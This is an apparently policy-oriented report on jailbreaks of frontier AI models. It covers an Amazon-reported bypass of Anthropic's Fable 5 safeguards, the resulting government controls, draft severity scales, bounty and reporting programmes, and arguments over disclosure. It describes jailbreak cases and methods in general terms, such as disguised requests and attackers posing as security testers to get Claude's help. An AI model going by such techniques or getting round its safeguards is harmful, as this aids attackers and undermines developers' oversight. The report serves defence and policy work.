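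The White House may also have had other motives. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report, based on an anonymous source, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak. The company was also suing the Pentagon in a separate dispute, though Sacks denied that the lawsuit was connected to the order. Because the order may have had several motives, it is weak evidence that the jailbreak was severe.

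An administration official's anonymous remark to Axios helps explain why the government and Anthropic didn't address each other's arguments. The official said the government didn't regard other models as national security threats because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a jailbreak of Fable 5 was alarming because of the abilities its safeguards were holding back. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by the answers the researchers had obtained, which weaker models could also give.

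Someone could have narrowed this disagreement by using the technique to ask Fable 5 for help that only a Mythos-level model can provide and checking whether it complied. Anthropic reported that the technique had exposed no such abilities but gave no details of how it had looked for them.

### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says the model may still provide information in a very small fraction of cases, but without enough detail to help an attacker.

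Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an essay for security professionals, reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) verified the 99% figure. Anthropic made a more limited claim, that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is a judgement about the safeguards in general, and it reached the public through Anthropic.

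The repair made Fable 5 block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish a figure for the increase, so outsiders can't weigh this drawback against the benefit. If Anthropic was right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the classifier mainly served to end the export controls, and it inconvenienced programmers to do so. By September the company was letting every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which was the main activity in Amazon's report.

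### Anthropic's draft scale

Once Fable 5 was available again, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic took the idea from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

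A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, such as vulnerability scanners and other models. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth of capability gain** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
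- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, assuming the attacker already has it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, as does one so easy to find that it might as well be public. A technique that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

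Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak that needs an experienced prompter but produces work that most professional hackers could not do would score low on ease of weaponization and high on capability gain.

The grader starts with capability gain. If that score is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. The grader can raise this level but never lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, because no fix is possible soon, or because the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with others.

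Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", which helps to explain why it adds the scores. If each score is roughly a logarithm, adding the scores amounts to multiplying the quantities they represent:

log(risk) ≈ log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(availability)

Multiplying the scores gives a risk of zero for a jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability. A scale that adds the scores needs a separate rule for this case, because a useless technique could still get points for being easy and well known.

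Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to discover the flaw when no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero.

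### CNAS's four axes

CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. The proposal is meant for a government deciding how to respond to a jailbreak in any subject, whereas Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity. CNAS also recommends four axes for judging severity, but it doesn't add them up or give a final grade.

Universality is the range of requests on which the jailbreak works, from a single prompt to many prompts across several domains. Depth is the kind of interaction it keeps working in, whether one exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting material is, from already available capabilities to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

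Depth has no direct equivalent on Anthropic's scale. CNAS cites an example from Anthropic's report on Fable 5, in which the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to agentic work. Serious cyberattacks usually take many steps, so a jailbreak that fails after one answer is much less useful to an attacker.

CNAS wants the US government to match its response to a jailbreak's assessed severity. The options range from having the developer fix the jailbreak to restricting access to users with verified identities or cutting off public access. The government could also help protect the systems that attackers are likely to target. In June, the government went almost directly to a measure that ended public access, before either side had published an assessment of the jailbreak's severity.

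### Grading the Amazon finding

The table applies both sets of axes to what is publicly known about Amazon's report.

| Question | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does an attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Nothing new, according to Anthropic's tests |
| How widely does it work? | Breadth of capability gain | Universality | Several vulnerabilities, all within cybersecurity |
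| Does it survive long tasks? | No separate axis | Depth | Not publicly known |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis | Apparently little to find flaws; less clear for a working attack |
| Who could get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion | Amazon reported it privately, but others might easily find it |

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the finding is CJS-0 and the other three scores don't matter. That rating depends heavily on what the grader compares. Anthropic checked whether other models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. A grader could instead try the technique on code with much harder flaws and check whether Fable 5 found any that other models missed. If it did, the capability gain would be above zero, even though weaker models could find every flaw in Amazon's report.

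Anthropic's own policy is stricter about writing exploits than about finding vulnerabilities. Its classifiers are supposed to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but the company considers finding the rest low-risk. The policy lists exploit development as a high-risk activity for the classifiers to block and makes no exception for exploits that other models can write. The single exploit in Amazon's report therefore fits poorly with Anthropic's description of the finding as routine defensive work, although a score of zero for capability gain would still make it CJS-0.

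A grader also has to decide what counts as another model being able to do the same thing. Suppose Fable 5 finds a flaw in 90% of runs and a weaker model finds it in 5%. After 60 runs, the weaker model has about a 95% chance of having found the flaw at least once, so both models can find it. But the attacker using the weaker model has to do many more runs and check more false alarms. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand's summary of the draft, a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires. Two graders could agree on all the test results and still disagree about whether the reduction is large enough to score above zero.

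If the score were above zero, the technique's simplicity would make the grade more severe. The Anthropic source who spoke to Axios said company officials told the administration that the jailbreak was relatively simple, as part of their case that it wasn't alarming. On the CJS scale, a simple technique scores higher for ease of weaponization and usually for discoverability. Amazon reported the jailbreak privately, which would suggest a discoverability score of 0, but if the technique consists of questions that any defender might ask, others could find it about as easily as if it were public.

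The result is less clear on CNAS's axes. The finding rates low on unlocks if Anthropic's tests are right, and no higher than the middle of the range on universality. Its diffusion rating depends on whether other teams had also found the technique, which is disputed. CNAS reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5, while Axios reports only that other companies contacted the government. If several teams had found the technique independently within three days, people with worse intentions could probably have found it too.

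### Who does the grading

A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has a conflict of interest. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers listen to its findings but dispute how severe they are, and decide alone when to update their safeguards. In the Amazon case, Anthropic chose the comparison models, ran the tests and announced the results.

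The rule that graders can't lower a provisional level gives only limited protection, because a developer that wants a low grade can give low scores from the start. This is easiest with the capability gain score, where a zero ends the process. Outsiders would also find that score the hardest to check, since they would need both the technique and access to the jailbroken model.

Government graders can have conflicts of interest too. The administration was in a legal dispute with Anthropic when it imposed the controls, and Anthropic says it at first received no written evidence. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for reported jailbreaks. They would reproduce each attack, try variations and test it on other developers' models before assessing the risk. Such a process could have independently tested Anthropic's main claim, that weaker models could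 do the same.

Anthropic has since promised to give designated government partners early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards. It also promised to share the safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks so that the partners can test them independently. Those tests would help establish whether a fix works, but Anthropic didn't promise to let anyone else decide a jailbreak's severity grade.

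The Resilient Cyber essay proposes giving the scale to an independent standards body instead, preferably OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security and is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities called AIVSS. The essay's author is a founding member of the AIVSS project and acknowledges the bias. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founding members, alongside US government agencies and other companies, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

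### A baseline that moves

Judging a jailbreak's severity by what it adds to existing tools makes sense if the aim is to stop attackers, because blocking an answer from Fable 5 achieves little if they can get it freely from another model. But this also makes severity depend on the least careful developers. When one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak that extracts the same help from a better-protected model is rated less severe, even though no one has fixed it.

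The comparison is fair only if the other models give the help without a jailbreak. Otherwise, Anthropic could dismiss a jailbreak of Fable 5 because a jailbroken GPT-5.5 gives the same help, and OpenAI could do the reverse. In its account of the tests, Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the other models needed a jailbreak to find the vulnerabilities. Moussouris's description of ordinary defensive questions suggests that they probably didn't.

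A low grade can also become too low as models improve. FAR.AI broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro with an unchanged jailbreak posted for an earlier model. A technique that unlocks nothing new in today's model may unlock much more in a stronger successor, so a CJS-0 finding is still worth keeping and retesting. Graders also need to record the date and the tools they used for comparison, or nobody will know when a grade is out of date.

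### What a severity grade leaves out

Severity is a poor measure of what a jailbreak shows about refusal training. Suppose a model refuses a plain request for help with an old, well-known exploit but complies when the user disguises the request. The attacker gains nothing, so the jailbreak is graded CJS-0. Yet the model has failed to recognise a request it was trained to refuse, and the same disguise might work on something dangerous.

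Grading on this scale stops when capability gain is zero, so graders don't have to find out how many other tasks the technique works on. That is what a developer most needs to know before retraining the model, because failures across many kinds of request suggest a general gap in refusal training, while a single failure may be a quirk of one prompt. A developer could keep this rule for deciding how urgently to respond and still test the technique on other tasks to inform retraining.

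The bypass Amazon found shows more about which requests Fable 5's classifiers blocked than about the model's trained refusals, because the blocks on routine vulnerability searches seem to come from the classifiers. Pliny's separate claim to have talked Fable 5 out of its refusals is more relevant to training, even though Anthropic considered the resulting answers harmless.

A grade for a technique also leaves out where companies use the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can act on a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Security teams found a similar problem with CVSS, which rates a flaw without considering whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected system is exposed to attackers. The essay cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing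 at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines with a method that considers more of this context.

These supplements to CVSS took years to appear, and most organisations never adjusted CVSS scores to their own systems. Resilient Cyber expects the same to happen with jailbreaks. If it is right, many customers will treat a developer's CJS grade as a full measure of their risk, including those who give the model access to much more than a chat window.

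### Developments since July

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but would not release it publicly. Outsiders therefore can't compare the framework with either proposal. They also can't tell whether the government would now judge a jailbreak by the answers it produces or by the abilities behind the safeguards.

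Anthropic began describing jailbreaks by severity in its September system card for Fable 5.1, which reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak. The industry had not yet agreed on a severity scale.

The main development came in November, when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, reportedly proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the system covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These closely resemble three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft. The Forum's *Publications* page had listed no such framework up to the end of July.

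The Forum also includes Amazon and Meta, which joined in 2024, so its proposal could give several competing developers a common vocabulary. That would make it harder for one company to define "critical" to suit itself. But the proposal comes from the developers' own association, and it doesn't commit any government to use the same grades the next time it considers taking a model offline.

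## Where a jailbreak can be reported, and on what terms

The options for reporting a jailbreak depend on who made the model and what the jailbreak gets it to do. When Anthropic began testing a bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic now pay for some jailbreaks, but Google, Meta and xAI still exclude them from the programmes that accept reports of ordinary security flaws.

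### Bounties for biological and chemical weapons

Someone who finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons in an OpenAI model can apply to the company's Bio Bounty Program. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for GPT-5.5 into a standing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and anyone OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

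OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which set out the April terms, required a single prompt to get answers to five biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. The full reward went to the first person to do this, and OpenAI could choose to pay less for partial successes. A technique that needs a long conversation would apparently not have qualified, though it could still help a patient attacker.

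Anthropic's bounty also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. In spring 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet released. It made the programme invite-only to give participants timely feedback. When that round ended in May 2025, participants moved to a new invite-only programme, initially for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports from people who had seen universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or other public platforms. Those reports are especially urgent because attackers can already copy the technique.

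Anthropic and OpenAI both demand broad secrecy. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A participant may therefore be unable to warn a government about a dangerous jailbreak, and it is unclear whether they may tell another developer whose model has the same weakness.

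Anthropic treats flaws in other companies' software very differently. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut its disclosure window for flaws that its own research uncovers from 90 days to 30 for serious ones and 45 for the rest. A patch usually removes a software flaw, whereas a fixed jailbreak can work again if the prompt is reworded. That difference is a good reason to keep the prompt secret for longer, but a much weaker reason to stop a finder from ever disclosing that the jailbreak existed.

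Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade submissions against rubrics that outsiders can't see. OpenAI has said publicly that an entry must answer all five questions, but not how good the answers have to be. If OpenAI rejects an entry, the NDA prevents the participant from asking an outside expert for a second opinion. Users of the forum Hacker News complained about this when OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, and one who was interested in the subject said signing an NDA was "a lot to ask".

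### Reporting without an invitation

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that anyone who is not accepted onto a bounty, or won't sign the NDA, has no safe way to report a jailbreak for these weapons directly to developers. This is slightly overstated for Anthropic, whose May 2026 policy for its public security bounty excludes jailbreaks but invites people to report them by email with enough detail to replicate the problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) also invites such reports but gives a different address. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, which confuses even experienced researchers.

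Emailing a report is still a poor substitute for a proper programme. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days, but it's unclear whether the promise covers jailbreaks, which both policies leave out of scope. Anthropic also hasn't published a standard for what it will fix.

The terms are much better for cybersecurity jailbreaks. When Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting such jailbreaks of that model on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit without an NDA, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

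| Route | Who can use it | Confidentiality | Who grades the report | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | NDA covers everything | OpenAI, with an unpublished rubric | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Invited researchers | No disclosure without consent, even after a repair | Anthropic, with an unpublished rubric | Up to $25,000 in the spring 2025 round |
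| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | Finder may publish after agreeing the timing | Anthropic, which has published a draft scale | None |
| Anthropic's email addresses | Anyone | Unclear, since the disclosure rules concern security flaws | Anthropic | None through the security bounty |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made the cyber programme more open because of outside pressure, not because cyber jailbreaks are less severe. The timing supports their view, since the programme began just after the government lifted its export controls on Fable 5. The difference could also have a safety reason. Defenders can fix a software flaw that a jailbreak reveals, but they have no equivalent fix for people's vulnerability to a pathogen. This would justify stricter rules about the answers a biology jailbreak produces, but it wouldn't explain why a finder can't tell another developer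 that its model is vulnerable.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Longpre and colleagues found that Google's AI bounty programme accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and directs reports of prohibited content to other channels. Google has said that disclosure programmes are not the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, pointing to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples. Anthropic took less than three weeks to build a classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report, but the published success rate covers only that technique, so Google may be right that a lasting repair takes longer. Its engineers would still need examples of what fails, and Google could accept reports without promising to fix each one quickly.

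The number of reports would be a better argument for Google's position. Far more people can find a narrow jailbreak than can break into Google's servers, so a company that paid for every jailbreak might spend a great deal on minor findings. OpenAI deals with this by paying the full reward only for universal jailbreaks. Google could do the same and accept reports of other jailbreaks without paying for them.

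Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the channels Google offers instead. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement and no way to track the report. They can also use a form to complain that an answer was unlawful in their country, though Google warns on the form that it may take no action. Neither channel lets users describe the technique, so Google may learn about one bad answer without learning about the jailbreak, which could produce hundreds more.

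Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. So does xAI, and Barton-Cooper received only an automated response from its safety email address. Published safety grades don't help someone reporting a jailbreak choose between companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026, although Google offers such people much less than the other two do.

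### Routes outside the developers

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models can ask a third party to notify all the companies. The oldest such third party is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. In January 2025, it published a note on a jailbreak of ChatGPT-4o. Three months later, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described two more that worked on many companies' products with almost the same wording.

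CERT/CC notified five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, which gave the companies between 17 and 50 days' notice. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", but thought that a weakness shared by so many products increased the risk.

CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had made statements and changed their services, but its vendor list includes a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural vulnerability. Readers can see when each company learned of the problem, but not which companies fixed it or whether any fix also worked against new wordings.

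FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released in July 2026, is meant to make such reports easier to send. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The tool has six required questions and shows up to 30 fields, depending on which are relevant. It then produces one report that developers, coordinators and incident databases can all read. The finder can choose the recipients, or download the report and send it privately.

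At launch, however, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. One connection is to CERT/CC's reporting platform. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts review each report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with affected developers and with companies that have built products on their models. They can also give the flaw a number in CVE, the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities. This helps businesses that use a vulnerable model and might otherwise never hear about the problem.

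Mozilla's 0DIN, the commercial alternative, pays for jailbreaks according to their severity and impact. It publishes a summary of each finding and also gives paying customers the full prompts, variants and patterns for detecting the attack, which they can use to protect their own products. But each additional customer increases the risk that a working prompt will leak, and the finder doesn't choose the customers.

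The Frontier Model Forum has also arranged an agreement under which members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Even if they use it heavily, members can share a finder's jailbreak only after one of them has received the report and taken it seriously.

Jailbreaks could also be reported to government institutes, which may be more independent than developers. *From bugs to bypasses*, published in September 2025 by AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, examines how far cybersecurity's disclosure methods can help with AI safeguards. An institute with expert testers could reproduce a jailbreak and judge its severity without relying on the developer. However, a bounty participant might need the developer's permission before telling the institute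 anything.

Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, three accept anonymous reports, eight coordinate with other organisations and nine allow public disclosure. These figures overstate the options for reporting jailbreaks. Google's bounty programme, for example, allows public disclosure but doesn't accept jailbreaks that only produce prohibited content.

### Legal risks and safe harbours

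Looking for a jailbreak usually breaks the developer's rules, because usage policies prohibit attempts to get harmful answers. The developer could ban the user's account or, in principle, sue. Many software companies reduce this risk with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules.

Anthropic promises not to take legal action over security research, but a jailbreaker can't be sure of qualifying. The company decides "in our sole determination" whether someone acted in good faith and followed its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. That policy excludes adversarial testing of models, although Anthropic welcomes the results of such testing by email. The promise covers only legal action, so it doesn't rule out a ban.

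Another condition, that researchers exploit a vulnerability no more than they need to prove it exists, fits jailbreaks badly. One demonstration may be enough for a flaw in a website, but a finder who wants to establish how often and how widely a jailbreak works has to make many more harmful requests. Barton-Cooper used 179 per test. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports of harmful outputs include how often those outputs appear. A researcher who follows this advice produces better evidence but may go beyond what the safe harbour permits.

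Longpre and other researchers called in 2024 for legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, and expanded the proposal in 2025. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, they want a legal safe harbour to protect evaluators from lawsuits and a technical one to protect them from punitive account bans. The technical one probably matters more to most people who find jailbreaks, since a developer can ban an account much more easily than it can sue.

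Attackers can pretend to be researchers. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they were testing defences for legitimate security firms. A developer that exempted anyone who made such a claim would weaken its monitoring considerably. It could instead register researchers before they start, or let them appeal to an independent reviewer after a ban. Registration would leave out people who find a jailbreak by accident, and an appeal would help people only after they had lost access.

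A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal law. In many places, possessing sexual images of children is illegal regardless of intent, so someone who produces them while testing a model may commit an offence. Only one of the 12 reporting systems gave guidance on this. FLARE-AI covers this in its first step and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the material.

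### Whether developers have to report a jailbreak

A developer that receives a report may not be legally required to tell anyone else, because new AI laws mainly concern incidents. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions that allows someone to violate a safety or security policy, and an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A jailbreak that only a researcher has used is clearly a flaw, but whether the developer has to report it depends on how a particular law defines an incident.

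California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

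All but the last require actual harm. The last concerns a model that deceives its developer, whereas in a jailbreak the user typically deceives the model. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody therefore seems to fall outside the duty, even if it gets the model to give accurate help with a chemical weapon.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach, so it probably leaves the same gap. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with serious incidents, which the EU's AI Act defines as events that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because indirect harm counts, the definition could cover an attack that someone planned with a jailbroken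 model, but it doesn't cover a jailbreak that nobody has used for harm.

*Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026) describes an industry proposal with a similar focus, under which the chipmaker Nvidia and its partners would share findings and recommend action after breaches involving AI agents.

A duty to report every jailbreak would be too broad. 0DIN found that 130 of its catalogued jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Claude Opus 4.8. Officials would learn little from that many minor reports. A more practical law would require developers to report universal jailbreaks, or those above a certain severity, before anyone used them. But the developer would usually be the first to grade a jailbreak's severity, so it could avoid the duty by giving a low grade.

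### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main proposal is an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year, verify who sent them, and grade each jailbreak on a standard scale with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, under an embargo long enough to allow a repair. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund the developers provide, and release figures on how long each company took to fix its models.

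Until such a body exists, they want developers to publish their grading rubrics, allow appeals to an independent expert and keep their programmes open all year. They would still let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers. People who find jailbreaks could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and could tell governments and other affected developers straight away.

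This narrows the disagreement with developers. The best reason for secrecy is that attackers could use a jailbreak before the developer repairs it, and an embargo addresses that risk. Some secrecy is also reasonable after a repair, because a new wording may still work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this too, since they would keep the prompt confidential. Neither reason requires a developer to stop a finder from revealing, months later, that a serious jailbreak existed and how long the repair took, and keeping those facts secret mainly protects the developer's reputation.

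Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also keeps developers quiet. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company that documents its product's risks may create evidence of negligence, so a developer might prefer not to acknowledge a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, as evidence that liability worries developers. OpenAI later backed away from the bill.

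This is a weak explanation for silence about jailbreaks. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but OpenAI is one of the two companies that pay for jailbreak reports. Ignoring an email also leaves evidence, because the finder keeps a copy. An unanswered warning might look worse in court than one the company had investigated. Understaffing or poor organisation could explain the silence equally well.

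The clearinghouse would save finders work. Barton-Cooper spent months contacting developers one by one, and a clearinghouse with established contacts could have sent the same warning in a day. The clearinghouse would also reduce the advantage of people who already know someone at a developer, though even Gleave's organisation gets no guarantee that developers will act on its findings.

But a clearinghouse would hold many of the most dangerous working jailbreaks in one place, which would make it an attractive target. Sharing them widely adds to the risk. If 12 organisations received a prompt and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be:

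1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

The clearinghouse could reduce this risk by running its own tests of the jailbreak, as CNAS proposes US agencies do, and sending the full prompt only to developers whose models are vulnerable. The severity grade and a general description could often be enough for governments.

The embargo would be harder to design. In traditional software, installing the patch is supposed to end most of the danger. A jailbreak may affect one company that repairs its model within weeks, another that never replies, and an open-weight model whose downloaded copies nobody can repair. If the embargo lasted until every model was safe, it might never end, leaving the finder no freer than under an NDA. A fixed deadline would avoid that, but some models would still be vulnerable when it passed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's limits on publishing the prompt would make a fixed deadline much less dangerous.

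Developers would fund the clearinghouse's bounties and help write its grading scale. This would leave them some influence over a body meant to check them, which could also compromise it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would both benefit from better terms, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave's organisation looks for them. This doesn't make their criticisms wrong, and most of the contract terms they object to are in the developers' own words.

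CERT/CC's 2025 note suggests that notifying developers is easier than getting answers from them. The centre reached seven developers in about a month without any special powers, but it could not make them explain what they had done. A clearinghouse would have the same problem unless developers agreed in advance to respond by a deadline, or a government required them to. CERT/CC already publishes the date it notified each developer. If it also published the date each developer's fix passed an independent retest, customers could at least compare how quickly developers act.

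## What to publish: the arguments over disclosing jailbreaks

Someone who has reported a jailbreak, or found nobody to report it to, still has to decide what to tell the public. They can reveal some facts immediately, hold others back until the jailbreak is fixed, and share the rest only with people who need them.

### Degrees of disclosure

| What the finder publishes | What the public and defenders gain | What attackers gain |
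|---|---|---|
| That a jailbreak exists, with the models, subjects and success rates | Customers and governments can compare models | They know which model to try first |
| The general class of weakness | Other developers can check their own models | They know where to start looking |
| Redacted transcripts | Readers can see how specific the answers were | Dangerous details, if the redaction is poor |
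| The method | Researchers can rebuild the attack and test defences | Skilled attackers can rebuild it too |
| The full prompt | Anyone can check the claim on any model | Anyone can use it, with no skill |

The table is ordered roughly from least to most useful to an attacker, but transcripts don't fit neatly because they can omit the prompt and still contain a dangerous recipe. The finder therefore has to decide separately how much to reveal about the jailbreak and how much about the model's response.

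Even a bare list of results carries some risk. Barton-Cooper hesitated to name the most vulnerable models because attackers as well as customers would read the list. He published the names anyway to give the models' developers a reason to improve.

### The case for publishing everything

Pliny the Liberator is the best-known advocate of openness. The podcast Latent Space, which interviewed Pliny in December 2025, describes BT6 as a hacker collective with 28 vetted members and a commitment to "radical transparency".

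Publishing a jailbreak puts pressure on developers to respond. A company can leave an email unanswered, as xAI apparently did with Barton-Cooper's, but it can't easily ignore a prompt that thousands of people are using. Publication also puts pressure on every affected company at once, including those with no reporting channel.

Secrecy may also keep a technique from people who could help defend against it. In Shen and colleagues' study, Discord users had one family of prompts for months before it reached public websites, where researchers and developers were more likely to see it.

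Publishing the full prompt and exact settings also lets outsiders run the attack themselves instead of trusting the attacker or the company. When Anthropic disputed Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, SecurityWeek's readers had to weigh screenshots against Anthropic's private review of its own logs.

The main harm from publishing a jailbreak comes in the days or weeks before developers fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that attackers could use a newly posted jailbreak to collect dangerous information from every affected model before the developers respond. The attackers would still have that information after the fix.

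### The case for confidentiality

The strongest reason to keep a jailbreak secret is that a repair prevents new answers but can't take back those the model has already given. If someone who intends harm gets one correct answer about a pathogen, that could matter more than any number of later refusals.

Publishing a finished jailbreak prompt also gives the result of an expert's work to people who could not have done it themselves. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave estimated that a determined expert now needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards. AISI often needed only hours to break GPT-5.6's safeguards, but its testers could see the classifiers' decisions. Gleave compared such jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws that attackers can exploit before the maker has a patch.

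Confidentiality protects the public only if the developer uses the time to fix the flaw. If it doesn't, other people can still find the technique, and the public doesn't know there is a problem. The confidentiality contracts attached to bounties can also deter people from reporting flaws. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

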